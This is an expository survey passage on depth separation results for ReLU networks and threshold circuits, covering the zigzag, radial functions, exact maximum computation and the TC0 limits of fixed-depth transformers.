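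A shallow network cannot even approximate the zigzag unless it has very many neurons. Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points at which the zigzag alternates between 0 and 1, and counts a network as correct at a point if its output is on the same side of 1/2 as the zigzag. If the network's output has p pieces, the points split into at most 2p runs of consecutive points, with the output staying on one side of 1/2 within each run. Because the zigzag alternates, the network is wrong on at least a third of the points in any run of three or more. Shorter runs contain at most 4p points in total. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least (2^k − 4p)/(3·2^k), which is at least 1/6 when p is at most 2^k/8. For k = 20, the 1/6 bound applies to every network with one hidden layer of up to 131,071 neurons or two hidden layers of up to 361 neurons each.

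*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to the average error over a cube of inputs, and to other kinds of neuron, such as those that take a maximum. For every k, some deep ReLU network differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons. As *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) restates the theorem, the deep network has 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons. At k = 12 that is 5,196 neurons, and the theorem only shows that a 12-layer network needs more than 4,096 to bring the average error below 1/64. The theorem first shows that depth saves neurons at k = 13, where the deep network has 6,603 and a 13-layer network needs more than 8,192.

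Telgarsky also proved that functions like the zigzag are rare. Suppose a network has a fixed layout, p adjustable weights and l layers, and a set of points is labeled 0 or 1 at random. If there are more than about p·l² points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it is very unlikely that any choice of weights gets more than three quarters of the labels right. A deep network can produce exponentially many bends, but only in regular patterns, because a few weights control them all.

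In this separation, the function has to be exponentially steep. The k-fold zigzag has slope 2^k, so for k = 20, moving x by about one millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. Stretching the input until the slope is 1 makes the interval 2^k long, so the exponential factor remains.

### Why the zigzag is easy for circuits

A circuit that receives x in binary can use the shortcut described earlier, deleting the first k digits after the point and, if the kth digit was 1, subtracting the remainder from 1.

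For x = 0.6875 and k = 3, applying the tent map step by step gives 0.625, 0.75 and 0.5. In binary, x is 0.1011. Deleting the first three digits after the point leaves 0.1, which is 1/2. The third digit was 1, so the answer is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before.

Flipping every remaining digit gives an answer to the subtraction that is too small by one unit in the last place. In the example, flipping 0.1 gives 0.0, and adding 1 in the last place gives 0.1 again. A circuit can combine the flip and the correction by flipping a remaining digit exactly when the kth digit is 1 and there is a 1 somewhere to the right of the remaining digit. One OR gate per digit can check for a 1 to the right. If the kth digit is 1 and all the remaining digits are 0, the answer is exactly 1, which the circuit can handle separately. The circuit has constant depth and uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, so the zigzag that separates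 deep networks from shallow ones is in AC0.

On hardware with limited precision, the zigzag disappears after enough applications of the tent map. If x has 24 digits after the binary point, each application removes one, so the 24th gives 0 or 1 and the 25th gives 0. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stores 24 significant binary digits, so 25 applications give 0 for every x between 1/2 and 1.

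### One extra layer in many dimensions

Telgarsky's function has a single input, and when the depth is large, one extra layer makes no noticeable difference. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved a gap between depth 2 and depth 3 that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Their function is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin.

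A depth-3 network can approximate any reasonable radial function. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate with short line segments. Each neuron in the second hidden layer adds these squares to approximate the squared distance from the origin, and together the second-layer neurons approximate the required function of that distance.

Eldan and Shamir showed that depth 2 is not enough by using Fourier analysis, which breaks a function down into waves. Each wave can be marked as a point in d-dimensional space, in the wave's direction from the origin and at a distance equal to its frequency. A hidden neuron in a depth-2 network depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so its output varies only in the direction of its weight vector. All its waves share that direction, so their points lie on a single line through the origin. The points for a depth-2 network with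 w hidden neurons therefore lie on w such lines.

To suit this picture, Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution with density φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of a ball centred on the origin. Multiplying a function by φ smears each mark over a ball of the same size, which thickens the lines into tubes. The average squared error equals the squared difference between the network's smeared marks and the target's, so any part of the target's smeared marks that lies outside the tubes counts in full as error.

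In high dimensions, a tube covers very little of the space. On a sphere around the origin with twice the tube's radius, one tube covers a third of the surface in two dimensions, 13% in three, and less than one part in 2^99 in 100. The target is nearly radial, so its marks are spread almost evenly over all directions. If a fixed share of them lies outside this sphere, a depth-2 network needs exponentially many tubes to cover them. To push the marks outwards, the target jumps between +1, −1 and 0 across about d² thin shells, with slightly smoothed edges. The shells' waves could cancel, but considering random signs shows that some choice of signs leaves enough of the waves uncancelled.

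For some constant c > 0, every depth-2 network of width up to c·e^(cd) has an average squared error of at least c, whereas a depth-3 network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes the target. The depth-2 bound holds for weights of any size, even if every neuron has a different activation function. The theorem is about large d, however. For d = 100, d^(19/4) is already about 3 billion, ignoring constants.

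Neither the steepness of this target nor the required accuracy is exponentially large. The theorem's weak point is its input distribution, which has a very heavy tail. The probability that an input lies beyond a given distance from the origin only halves when that distance doubles, so the average distance is infinite. Any ReLU network whose output keeps growing in some range of directions has infinite average squared error under this distribution. Safran notes that cutting off the tail cannot fix this, because the tail may contain all of a network's error.

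### Ordinary distributions and limited weights

Similar gaps hold for much more ordinary inputs if the weights of the depth-2 network cannot be too large. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) shows this for the function sin(πd³s), where s is the inner product of two points on a sphere. A depth-2 network with weights up to exponential size needs a number of neurons exponential in d·log d to approximate this function, while a depth-3 network of width 16πd⁵/ε approximates it to within ε.

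Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, proved a gap between deep and shallow networks for the standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from the same bell curve. Their function is sin(4π√d·|x|²), where |x| is the distance from the origin. For d = 100, |x|² mostly lies between 86 and 114, and the sine completes about 570 cycles in that range. Bortolotto and colleagues checked all their proofs with the software Lean.

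The proof uses the fact that rotating the input doesn't change the target's value. Replacing a neuron's output with its average over all rotations of the input therefore leaves its overlap with the target the same, but removes nearly all of the neuron's fast oscillations. The proof splits functions into polynomials of increasing degree, and at degree d or above, the averaging shrinks a neuron's share by a factor of at least 2^(d/4), or about 34 million for d = 100. The sine oscillates too fast for polynomials of lower degree to approximate it well, so each neuron contributes almost nothing to it. A depth-2 network therefore needs at least c·2^(d/4)/(4M) neurons for some constant c > 0, where M measures the largest contribution from a single neuron.

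Because this bound depends on M, it shows only that either the width or the weights must be exponentially large. Proving that the width must be exponentially large therefore requires a limit on the weights. If the weights have no limit and all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, the known exponential gaps between depths 2 and 3 require a function that is exponentially steep or an accuracy that is exponentially fine.

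*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the weights in its lower bound for constant-depth networks of polynomial width. The bounds on the weights and activation functions can grow only like a tiny power of d, the number of inputs. For two hidden layers, the exponent must be less than 1/4,096, which for a million inputs allows a value of at most 1.004.

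### When smooth functions are easy

The target functions of Eldan and Shamir, of Daniely, and of Bortolotto and colleagues all oscillate faster as d grows. If a function's steepness and the required accuracy stay fixed as d grows, and the inputs are spread evenly over the cube, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate it. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* that the first-layer weights can be random, so that only the output weights depend on the function.

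Their proof also treats the function as a sum of waves. If the function's slope is at most L, its fast waves contribute little, and dropping them causes only a small error ε. On the cube, a list of d whole numbers gives each wave's frequency and direction. The remaining waves are those whose numbers have squares adding up to at most s, where s is proportional to (L/ε)². Such a list has at most s nonzero entries, so at most (2d + 1)^s waves remain, which is polynomial in d for fixed s. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a single hidden layer can approximate it.

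This polynomial can still be very large. For d = 1,000 and s = 4, there are about 660 billion such lists, and halving the error makes s four times as large. Hsu and colleagues prove that networks with random first-layer weights cannot avoid this growth, but a depth-2 network with well-chosen weights might need fewer neurons.

Smooth functions are easy to approximate partly because they vary little on typical inputs. If inputs are distributed uniformly over the cube, a function with slope at most 1 has a standard deviation of at most 2/π, or about 0.64, in any number of dimensions, so a constant already approximates it roughly. Its values can still span an interval as long as 2√d, the distance between opposite corners.

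A distribution that concentrates on particular points can restore the gap for smooth functions. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found a function on the unit ball whose steepness does not grow with the dimension d, and which a depth-3 network of polynomial size can approximate to any required accuracy. No depth-2 network gets the error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. Most inputs lie close to one of exponentially many points, each representing a pair of bit strings, and the function encodes the inner product of the two strings modulo 2. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues used the same inner product function to separate depth 3 from depth 2 for threshold circuits.

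The lower bound for threshold circuits applies to circuits that are correct on every string, but an approximating network may be wrong on some. Safran and colleagues extend the bound to approximating networks by replacing each string with random variants that have the same inner product modulo 2. A network with a small average error is correct on most variants, so combining its outputs on many of them gives a network that is correct on every string. By the circuit bound, the combined network must have exponential width or weights, so the original must too.

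### A gap between every two neighbouring depths

For ten years after the work of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths of 3 or more. In August 2026 Safran proved the hierarchy described earlier, which covers every pair of neighbouring depths and puts no limit on the weights. For k = 10 and d = 40, a depth-k network needs a width above 1.5 billion to get its average squared error below 1/24, while a depth-(k + 1) network computes the function exactly with a width of about 2.6 million, ignoring the constant.

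The construction starts with a single tent, 1 − |x₁|, which depends only on the first coordinate. The inputs are spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1. A depth-1 network can only take a weighted sum and add a constant, so its best approximation is the constant 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/12.

Each further step hides copies of the previous function inside a new one:

1. Place 2^d tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube, and put a shrunken copy of the previous function in each of them.
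2. Add a hidden layer of width proportional to d⁴ that maps every tiny cube onto the full-sized one. The network for the previous function can then do the rest.
3. Spread the inputs evenly over the tiny cubes, so that all the copies count equally.

The new layer works like the fold in the tent map, except that it produces 2^d copies instead of two.

Suppose a network with one layer too few is used to approximate the new function. The output of each neuron in its first hidden layer bends along a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1. The construction ensures that no hyperplane passes through more than d of the tiny cubes, so w neurons leave at least 2^d − wd cubes without a bend. Inside such a cube, every first-layer neuron either outputs zero or computes a weighted sum, which the next layer could have computed directly from the input. The network therefore has to approximate the previous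 function there with one layer fewer.

After k − 1 steps, only the final weighted sum is left, and its error is 1/12. Counting only the cubes without bends at each step gives a total error of at least (1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1). For any width w up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)), the factor (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1) is at least 1/2, so the total error is at least 1/24, as the theorem states.

The hard part is ensuring that no hyperplane meets more than d of the tiny cubes. If they sat exactly at the corners of the large cube, the hyperplane through one of its faces would meet half of them. For d = 40 that is about 550 billion cubes, and a single neuron could bend in all of them. Safran shifts the corners slightly so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, then shrinks the tiny cubes until no hyperplane meets more than d of those either. This requires scaling them by a factor of about 2^(−C·d³) for some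 constant C.

The exponential scale comes from this shrinking, because functions squeezed into such tiny cubes are extremely steep. Safran stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1, which moves every input to a distance of at least 2^(c(k−1)d³) from the origin, for some constant c > 0. With k = 10 and d = 40, and ignoring the constant, this distance has about 576,000 binary digits. The largest number in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has 1,024. The theorem therefore shows what depth can do in principle, but its inputs do not resemble realistic data.

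Rescaling the inputs again to a smaller range would make the function exponentially steep. Nobody knows whether some exponential scale is necessary. A proof that removes it while keeping the gap at every depth would settle long-standing open questions about threshold circuits, so finding one is likely to be hard. No such consequence is known for separating depth 4 from depth 3, and Safran suggests starting there.

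### Depth 4 against depth 3 on the cube

Safran also proved a gap between depths 4 and 3 for networks that must match a function exactly, using a function without exponentially large values or slopes. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most 2√d. A depth-4 network with hidden layers of width proportional to d⁴, 2d and 1 computes it. Any depth-3 network that matches it everywhere on the cube [−1, 1]^d needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first hidden layer, which is about 13.7 billion for d = 40.

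The construction begins with a pyramid, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − ... − |x_d|). Along the pyramid's edge there are 2^(d−1) points near which no depth-2 network of any width can match it. In a suitable two-dimensional slice through such a point, with coordinates u and v, the function equals the smaller of u and v if both are positive, and 0 otherwise. Its graph has creases along the positive half of the u-axis, the positive half of the v-axis and the diagonal between them, all ending at the point. In a depth-2 network, each neuron's crease runs along an entire straight line with constant sharpness, so creases cannot end at a point.

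For each of these points, a depth-3 network therefore needs a first-layer neuron that bends exactly there. Otherwise the first layer would compute only weighted sums near that point, and the network would act like a depth-2 network there. In the original pyramid, many of the points lie on one hyperplane, so a single neuron could bend at all of them. Safran uses the same shifting layer as in the hierarchy to move the points so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, and each neuron can then bend at no more than d points.

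Safran compares the scales of such results by multiplying the radius of the input region by the function's steepness and dividing by the range of its values. Stretching the input or the output does not change this number. It is at most 2d for the function on the cube, proportional to 2^k for the k-fold zigzag, and 2 to a power proportional to d³ for the depth-4 function in the hierarchy.

Because the network must agree with the function exactly, the proof can examine arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of the function's hard points. A depth-3 network of moderate width could be slightly wrong at every one of these points and still stay close to the function across the whole cube.

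## Exact values, rounding and the barrier to stronger depth separations

Many depth lower bounds no longer hold if the shallow network may make small errors. For functions whose inputs and values are of moderate size, a lower bound that still holds after rounding would usually imply a lower bound for threshold circuits that theorists have sought for decades.

### A product of square roots

The function of Krishnan and Mossel multiplies together the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1, so for the primes 2, 3 and 5 the input 101 gives √2·√5 = √10. Their network multiplies in one factor per layer, keeping a running product a. If the next bit is x and its prime is p, two neurons compute the new product as

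ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(a√p − M(1 − x)),

where M is a constant at least as large as any value the product can reach. If x = 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first passes a on unchanged. If x = 1, the first outputs 0 and the second gives a√p. The network has depth n + 1, because adding up the last pair takes one more layer.

Krishnan and Mossel show that shallow networks need to be wide by counting paths. Suppose a network of depth d and width w computes the function. On any input, each neuron either outputs 0 or passes on its weighted sum, so the network's output is a sum over paths from an input bit or a constant to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on and it does not start from a 0, and otherwise it contributes nothing. These products don't depend on the input, so each of the 2^n outputs is the sum of a subset of the same K numbers, where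 K is the number of paths and is at most proportional to w^d.

The proof relies on a theorem that Abram Besicovitch published in 1940. It implies that a combination of 1, √2, √3, √6 and the other outputs with integer coefficients equals 0 only if all the coefficients are 0. However, any K + 1 selections from K numbers have a combination that equals 0 with integer coefficients that are not all 0. For example, two numbers u and v allow the selections u, v and u + v, and u + v − (u + v) = 0. The 2^n outputs have no such combination, so K is at least 2^n, and w^d is at least proportional to 2^n. Counting the different outputs would not help, because K numbers allow 2^K selections, and a single weighted sum, x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + ..., already takes 2^n different values.

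For n = 100, ignoring the constant factor, a depth-5 network needs width of about a million, and a depth-10 network needs about 1,000. The bound holds for weights of any size, because the proof uses only the number of paths.

### What rounding changes

The argument fails if the outputs are rounded, no matter how many digits are kept. Rounded outputs are fractions, and any two fractions satisfy a relation with whole-number coefficients, such as 3·(1/2) − 2·(3/4) = 0.

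The constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit for the first N binary digits of the product adds logarithms. It stores the logarithm of each square root to slightly more than N digits and adds the ones whose input bits are 1, using the constant-depth method for adding many numbers. It then approximates the exponential of the sum with the first terms of the Taylor series. For the input 101, the sum is 0.3466 + 0.8047 = 1.1513, and e^1.1513 ≈ 3.162 ≈ √10.

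We can turn this circuit back into a ReLU network, with a final weighted sum that converts the digits into a number. The resulting network has constant depth, polynomial size and an error below 2^(−n). The function is therefore hard for shallow networks only because computing it exactly requires infinitely many correct digits.

### The maximum of n numbers

The maximum of n numbers is the standard test of exact computation because a method for computing it extends to every function a ReLU network can compute. These functions are continuous and consist of finitely many flat pieces. In 2005 Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun showed that any such function with n inputs can be built by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 weighted sums, each with a constant added.

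A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers with one hidden layer of three neurons, since max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). For a longer list, it can compare the numbers in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one number remains. This uses log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, for n numbers. For ten numbers, it uses four hidden layers, with 15, 8, 5 and 3 neurons.

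A network with one hidden layer cannot exactly compute the maximum of even three numbers. The graph of the maximum has creases that end where all three numbers are equal, but the creases of such a network never end, as in the pyramid example from the previous section. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers than the tournament uses. The smallest open case was five numbers, for which the tournament uses three hidden layers.

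*Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) refuted the conjecture by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) then reached twelve numbers by fixing a symmetric form for the network, which reduced finding the weights to solving linear equations. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives an explicit identity for six numbers that can be verified by hand.

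*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for any n. A depth-3 network of unlimited width can therefore compute exactly any function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute.

Their basic building block takes two hidden layers and computes the larger of one weighted sum and a sum of pairwise maxima, as in max(a, max(b, c) + max(d, e)), where each letter stands for a weighted sum of the inputs. The proof expresses the maximum of n numbers as a signed sum of blocks by translating functions into shapes. A shape defines a function whose value at x is the largest inner product p·x over all points p in the shape. The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, the maximum of four to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of n to a simplex, the analogous shape with n corners. One hidden layer produces sums of line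 segments, such as parallelograms, and each block corresponds to a pyramid whose base is such a sum.

One version of the proof scales the simplex by a factor of n and cuts it along the coordinate planes. For n = 3, this divides a triangle of side 3 into three triangles of side 1 and three parallelograms. Brunck and colleagues found a collection of pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively, that covers each small triangle −2 times and each parallelogram once. The parallelograms need only one hidden layer, so apart from easy terms the pyramids add up to −6 copies of the small triangle. Dividing by −6 gives the maximum of three numbers. For general n, the divisor is n! or −n!, and the leftover terms are maxima of fewer numbers, which the same method handles. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed key constructions for this version and wrote a computer-checked proof.

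### What two hidden layers cost

The known networks with two hidden layers are very large. Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives an explicit one with n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer and 2^Θ(n log n) in the second. For ten numbers, its formulas give 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, compared with 31 in total for the tournament.

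Nobody knows whether the second layer has to be so large. The first layer is close to the minimum size, because any network with two hidden layers needs at least n(n − 1)/2 − 4n/3 neurons there, or 32 for ten numbers. For the second layer, Zimmermann found no lower bound that grows with n. For larger fixed depths, *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the width must grow faster than n, by a margin that shrinks as the depth increases. An exponential gap between depth 3 and the tournament is therefore plausible but unproved.

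The gap is proved for a different function, Safran's depth-4 function on the cube, described in the previous section, which needs exponentially many first-layer neurons at depth 3. Together with the theorem of Brunck and colleagues, this means that exact computation with real weights never requires depth beyond 3, but greater depth can reduce the number of neurons exponentially.

The theorem also depends on which weights are allowed. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the original conjecture for whole-number weights, showing that such networks need log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended this to weights that are fractions whose denominators are powers of a fixed number N. If a prime p does not divide N, the network needs at least log_p n hidden layers, rounded up. Floating-point numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers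 of 2, so p can be 3. A network with floating-point weights and two hidden layers therefore cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, even with exact arithmetic.

Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, studies which multiples of the maximum a network with two hidden layers can compute using whole-number weights. Such a network can compute twice the maximum of six numbers but not the maximum itself. For seven numbers the smallest possible multiple is either 2 or 6, and which one was still open in November 2026. Floating-point weights are enough to compute the maximum of seven numbers if the multiple is 2, but not if it is 6, because dividing by 6 requires thirds, which floating-point numbers cannot represent exactly.

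These obstacles also disappear when the network only has to approximate the maximum. The maximum is 1-Lipschitz, so by the theorem of Hsu and colleagues, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate it on the cube to any fixed accuracy.

### From networks back to threshold circuits

We can therefore conclude little about approximation from results about exact values. Vardi and Shamir showed in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that an approximation separation between two fixed depths would usually settle an open problem about circuits. Suppose some network of constant depth k′ and polynomial width can approximate a function of d inputs, but no depth-k network of polynomial width can, where 4 ≤ k < k′. Then some function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

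"Approximate" here means that the average squared error can be made smaller than 1 divided by any chosen polynomial in d. The theorem has these conditions:

- **Inputs of moderate size.** All but a tiny share of the inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin.
- **No extreme concentration.** When all the other coordinates are fixed, the probability density of the remaining one rarely exceeds a polynomial. A second version of the theorem covers inputs on a grid with polynomially fine spacing.
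- **Values of moderate size.** Cutting off the function's values at some polynomial limit changes it very little.
- **Fixed depths.** Neither k nor k′ grows with d.

The function may be as steep as one likes.

The proof converts a network with weights of any size into one with weights no larger than a polynomial:

1. Add a layer that clips the output to a polynomial range.
2. Round every input coordinate to the nearest point on a polynomially fine grid, and write the result in binary.
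3. Replace the weights with fractions that have polynomially many digits. There are now only finitely many possible inputs, so this can be done with a system of linear inequalities, much as in the results of Muroga and Maass.
4. Carry out the network's arithmetic on strings of bits with a threshold circuit, then convert the answer back to a number.

Rounding the inputs is the risky step, because a network with huge weights can be so steep that a tiny change in its input greatly changes its output. To control this, Vardi and Shamir round one coordinate at a time. With the other coordinates fixed, the output is made of straight pieces, and their number is polynomial because the depth is constant. If the output stays between −1 and 1, any piece with a slope above a billion is shorter than 2 billionths, so 1,000 such pieces have a total length of less than 2 millionths. Since the inputs are not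 too concentrated, they rarely land on or near a steep piece. Elsewhere, rounding to a fine enough grid changes the output only slightly.

Each layer of the original network turns into about three, so a network of depth k becomes one of depth 3k + 3. The first layer writes the input in binary, the middle 3k + 1 layers form a threshold circuit, and the last layer reads off the answer.

Suppose that a polynomial-width network of depth 6 can approximate some function but none of depth 5 can. Converting the depth-6 network produces a threshold circuit of depth 19. If a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth 3 computed the same function of bits, it could replace the depth-19 circuit. Together with the layers before and after it, the depth-3 circuit would then form a depth-5 network that approximates the original function, contradicting the assumption. The function that the depth-19 circuit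 computes therefore separates threshold depth 3 from threshold depth 19.

A separation above depth 4 would solve an open problem, since it would imply that some function with constant-depth circuits has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 2, even with unlimited weights. A separation above depth 5 would imply the same for threshold circuits of depth 3. Separations above depth 6 or more would concern threshold circuits of depth 4 or more, where the natural-proofs barrier applies.

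If both networks are limited to polynomially large weights, the corresponding theorem is about threshold circuits with small weights. Its consequence at k = 4 already follows from the result of Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, but its consequences at k = 5 and above are still open.

The theorem does not cover separations between depth 3 and larger constant depths, but Vardi and Shamir show that the kinds of function used in the separations known in 2020 cannot provide such a separation. These functions depend only on the distance from the origin or on a single coordinate. If a constant-depth network can approximate such a function on well-behaved inputs, then a depth-3 network of polynomial width can as well.

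### Yes-or-no outputs

Krishnan and Mossel give a much shorter argument for networks that take bits and give a yes-or-no answer. A threshold circuit of depth k − 1 translates into a network of depth k, so if no polynomial-size network of depth k computes a function of bits, no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k − 1 computes it either.

This argument needs no conditions on the inputs, and the deeper network need not have constant depth. It also implies that any growing separation would be hard to prove. If someone proved that networks for some explicit function need depth that grows with n, even as slowly as log log log n, that function would lie outside TC0, and no such proof is known for any function in P.

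Krishnan and Mossel suggest replacing their exact property of the square roots with an approximate one. If K paths are enough to compute a function, the list of its 2^n outputs lies in a space of at most K dimensions. A function whose list stayed far from every such space, even after rounding to polynomially many digits, would be hard for shallow networks that round. Their product of square roots does not have this property, since constant-depth circuits can compute its leading digits. Finding a function that does would be as hard as proving a lower bound for threshold circuits, but this approach would turn the problem into one about how closely algebraic numbers can approximate each other, which number theorists have studied extensively.

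### Functions that are not too steep and not too hard to compute

Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not cover separations between constant and growing depth, such as Telgarsky's. In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) extend the barrier to these separations for functions they call benign. A benign function maps the cube [0, 1]^d to values between 0 and 1, its steepness is at most polynomial in d, and a program can compute it to about log d binary digits in exponential time.

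They prove that if polynomial-size networks of some constant depth k ≥ 4 cannot approximate a benign function, then some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth k − 2. The result holds for any input distribution that doesn't concentrate any single coordinate too much. If the function is computable in polynomial time, the hard problem would lie in P. The theorem doesn't assume that a deeper network can approximate the function better, so it also covers separations between depth 4 and any growing depth.

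The proof is simpler than Vardi and Shamir's because the function is not steep. Rounding each coordinate to a number of digits proportional to log d changes the function's value only slightly, so the function becomes a problem about bits, solvable in exponential time. If depth-(k − 2) threshold circuits solved this problem, adding a layer at each end would give a depth-k network for the original function.

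Both conditions are needed. Telgarsky's zigzag is easy to compute but exponentially steep. Vardi and colleagues show that there is a function with slope at most 1 that no polynomial-size network of any depth, with weights of polynomial length, can approximate to every accuracy of 1/polynomial. The proof only shows that, up to the required accuracy, there are more functions with slope at most 1 than there are networks, so it gives no way to compute the hard one.

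### Barriers to size separations

The same questions arise if depth is unlimited and only the number of neurons counts. Vardi and colleagues show that if networks of size proportional to d·(log d)² cannot approximate some benign function computable in polynomial time, then some problem in P has no threshold circuits of linear size. Rounding each of the d coordinates to about log d bits gives d·log d input bits, and the answer has about log d bits. If each answer bit had a circuit of size linear in the number of input bits, the total size would be about d·(log d)², which was assumed to be too small.

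OpenAI's superlinear bound for element distinctness does not settle this, because it counts two-input gates. One threshold gate with thousands of inputs can replace thousands of two-input gates, so a circuit with linearly many threshold gates can be far more powerful than a two-input circuit with linearly many gates.

Vardi and colleagues prove a bound just below this level. They construct a benign function that networks of size proportional to d can approximate but networks much smaller than d/log d cannot. The function is hard because it is based on the inner product modulo 2 of two strings. The proof uses a game like that of Karchmer and Wigderson, in which Alice holds one string, Bob holds the other, and both know the network. They go through the neurons layer by layer, working out which are on. Once they know this for the earlier layers, the input to the next neuron is a weighted sum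 of Alice's bits plus a weighted sum of Bob's bits, so they can find its sign by exchanging about log d bits. Computing the inner product takes a number of bits proportional to d, even if the players may use random choices and sometimes make mistakes. The network must therefore have at least about d/log d neurons, whatever its depth. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, this is about 50,000 neurons.

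### Which condition each separation gives up

Each separation that theorists have proved either stays below depth 4 or gives up one of the conditions that make the barriers apply.

| Result | Depths it separates | How it avoids the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely's sine function | 2 and 3 | The shallow network has depth below 4 |
| Telgarsky's zigzag | Constant and growing | The function is exponentially steep |
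| Safran's hierarchy | k and k + 1, for every k ≥ 2 | The inputs are exponentially far from the origin |
| Safran's function on the cube | 3 and 4 | The network must match the function exactly |
| Krishnan and Mossel's product | Constant and n + 1 | The network must match the function exactly |

Rescaling Safran's hierarchy to fit inside the unit cube would pack the inputs into exponentially small cubes, which breaks the condition on concentration instead.

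When networks only need to approximate well-behaved functions, the only known separation between constant depths is between depths 2 and 3. Separating depth 3 from larger constant depths is the only open case without a barrier of this kind.

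## Serial computation in transformers and chain of thought

In a single run, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can do only about as many steps in a row as it has layers. If the number of layers is fixed and the network computes with numbers of moderate length, one run can solve only problems in TC0. The same network can solve every problem in P if it can write intermediate text and read it back.

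### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates the vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, each position takes a weighted average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. In the feedforward stage, a small ReLU network updates each position separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token.

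All positions go through layer 1 at the same time, then through layer 2, and so on. The number of steps in a row therefore depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem about threshold circuits. They assume that the vector at each position has at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. A circuit can then reproduce a layer as follows:

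1. For every pair of positions, find the score that measures how well their vectors match. The score depends on at most 2c·log n bits, so there are at most n^(2c) cases, and a depth-3 circuit can store them all in a table.
2. Add up the n scores for each position, which takes constant depth with threshold gates.
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the matching vector, again with a table.
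4. Add up the n weighted vectors.
5. Use one more table for the feedforward stage.

If a circuit of depth a can add n numbers, each layer takes depth 9 + 2a, and a transformer with L layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)·L. This depth is constant when L is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with memory proportional to log n can print the circuits, so the limit applies to uniform TC0, which lies inside P.

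The tables have polynomial size only in a formal sense. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so a table for two such vectors would have 2^131,072 entries. Circuits that do the arithmetic directly, like those for ReLU networks, avoid the tables. The theorem also holds for vectors whose length grows as a fixed power of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to numbers with far more bits than any practical hardware uses.

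Real hardware is more restrictive because it rounds every result to a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-depth transformer with such rounding can solve only problems in AC0 in one pass. Rounding prevents it from counting accurately on long inputs. For example, a standard 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. Parity is not in AC0, so these transformers cannot compute it for arbitrarily long strings in one pass.

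If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations of five objects, or evaluate every logical formula, in one pass. The weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P is enough to rule out solving P-complete problems in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of these problems include deciding whether a set of if-then rules is consistent and whether a grammar supplied in the prompt can generate a given string.

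They also show that a transformer can evaluate any threshold circuit of fixed depth if the prompt contains its description, so the TC0 upper bound is nearly tight.

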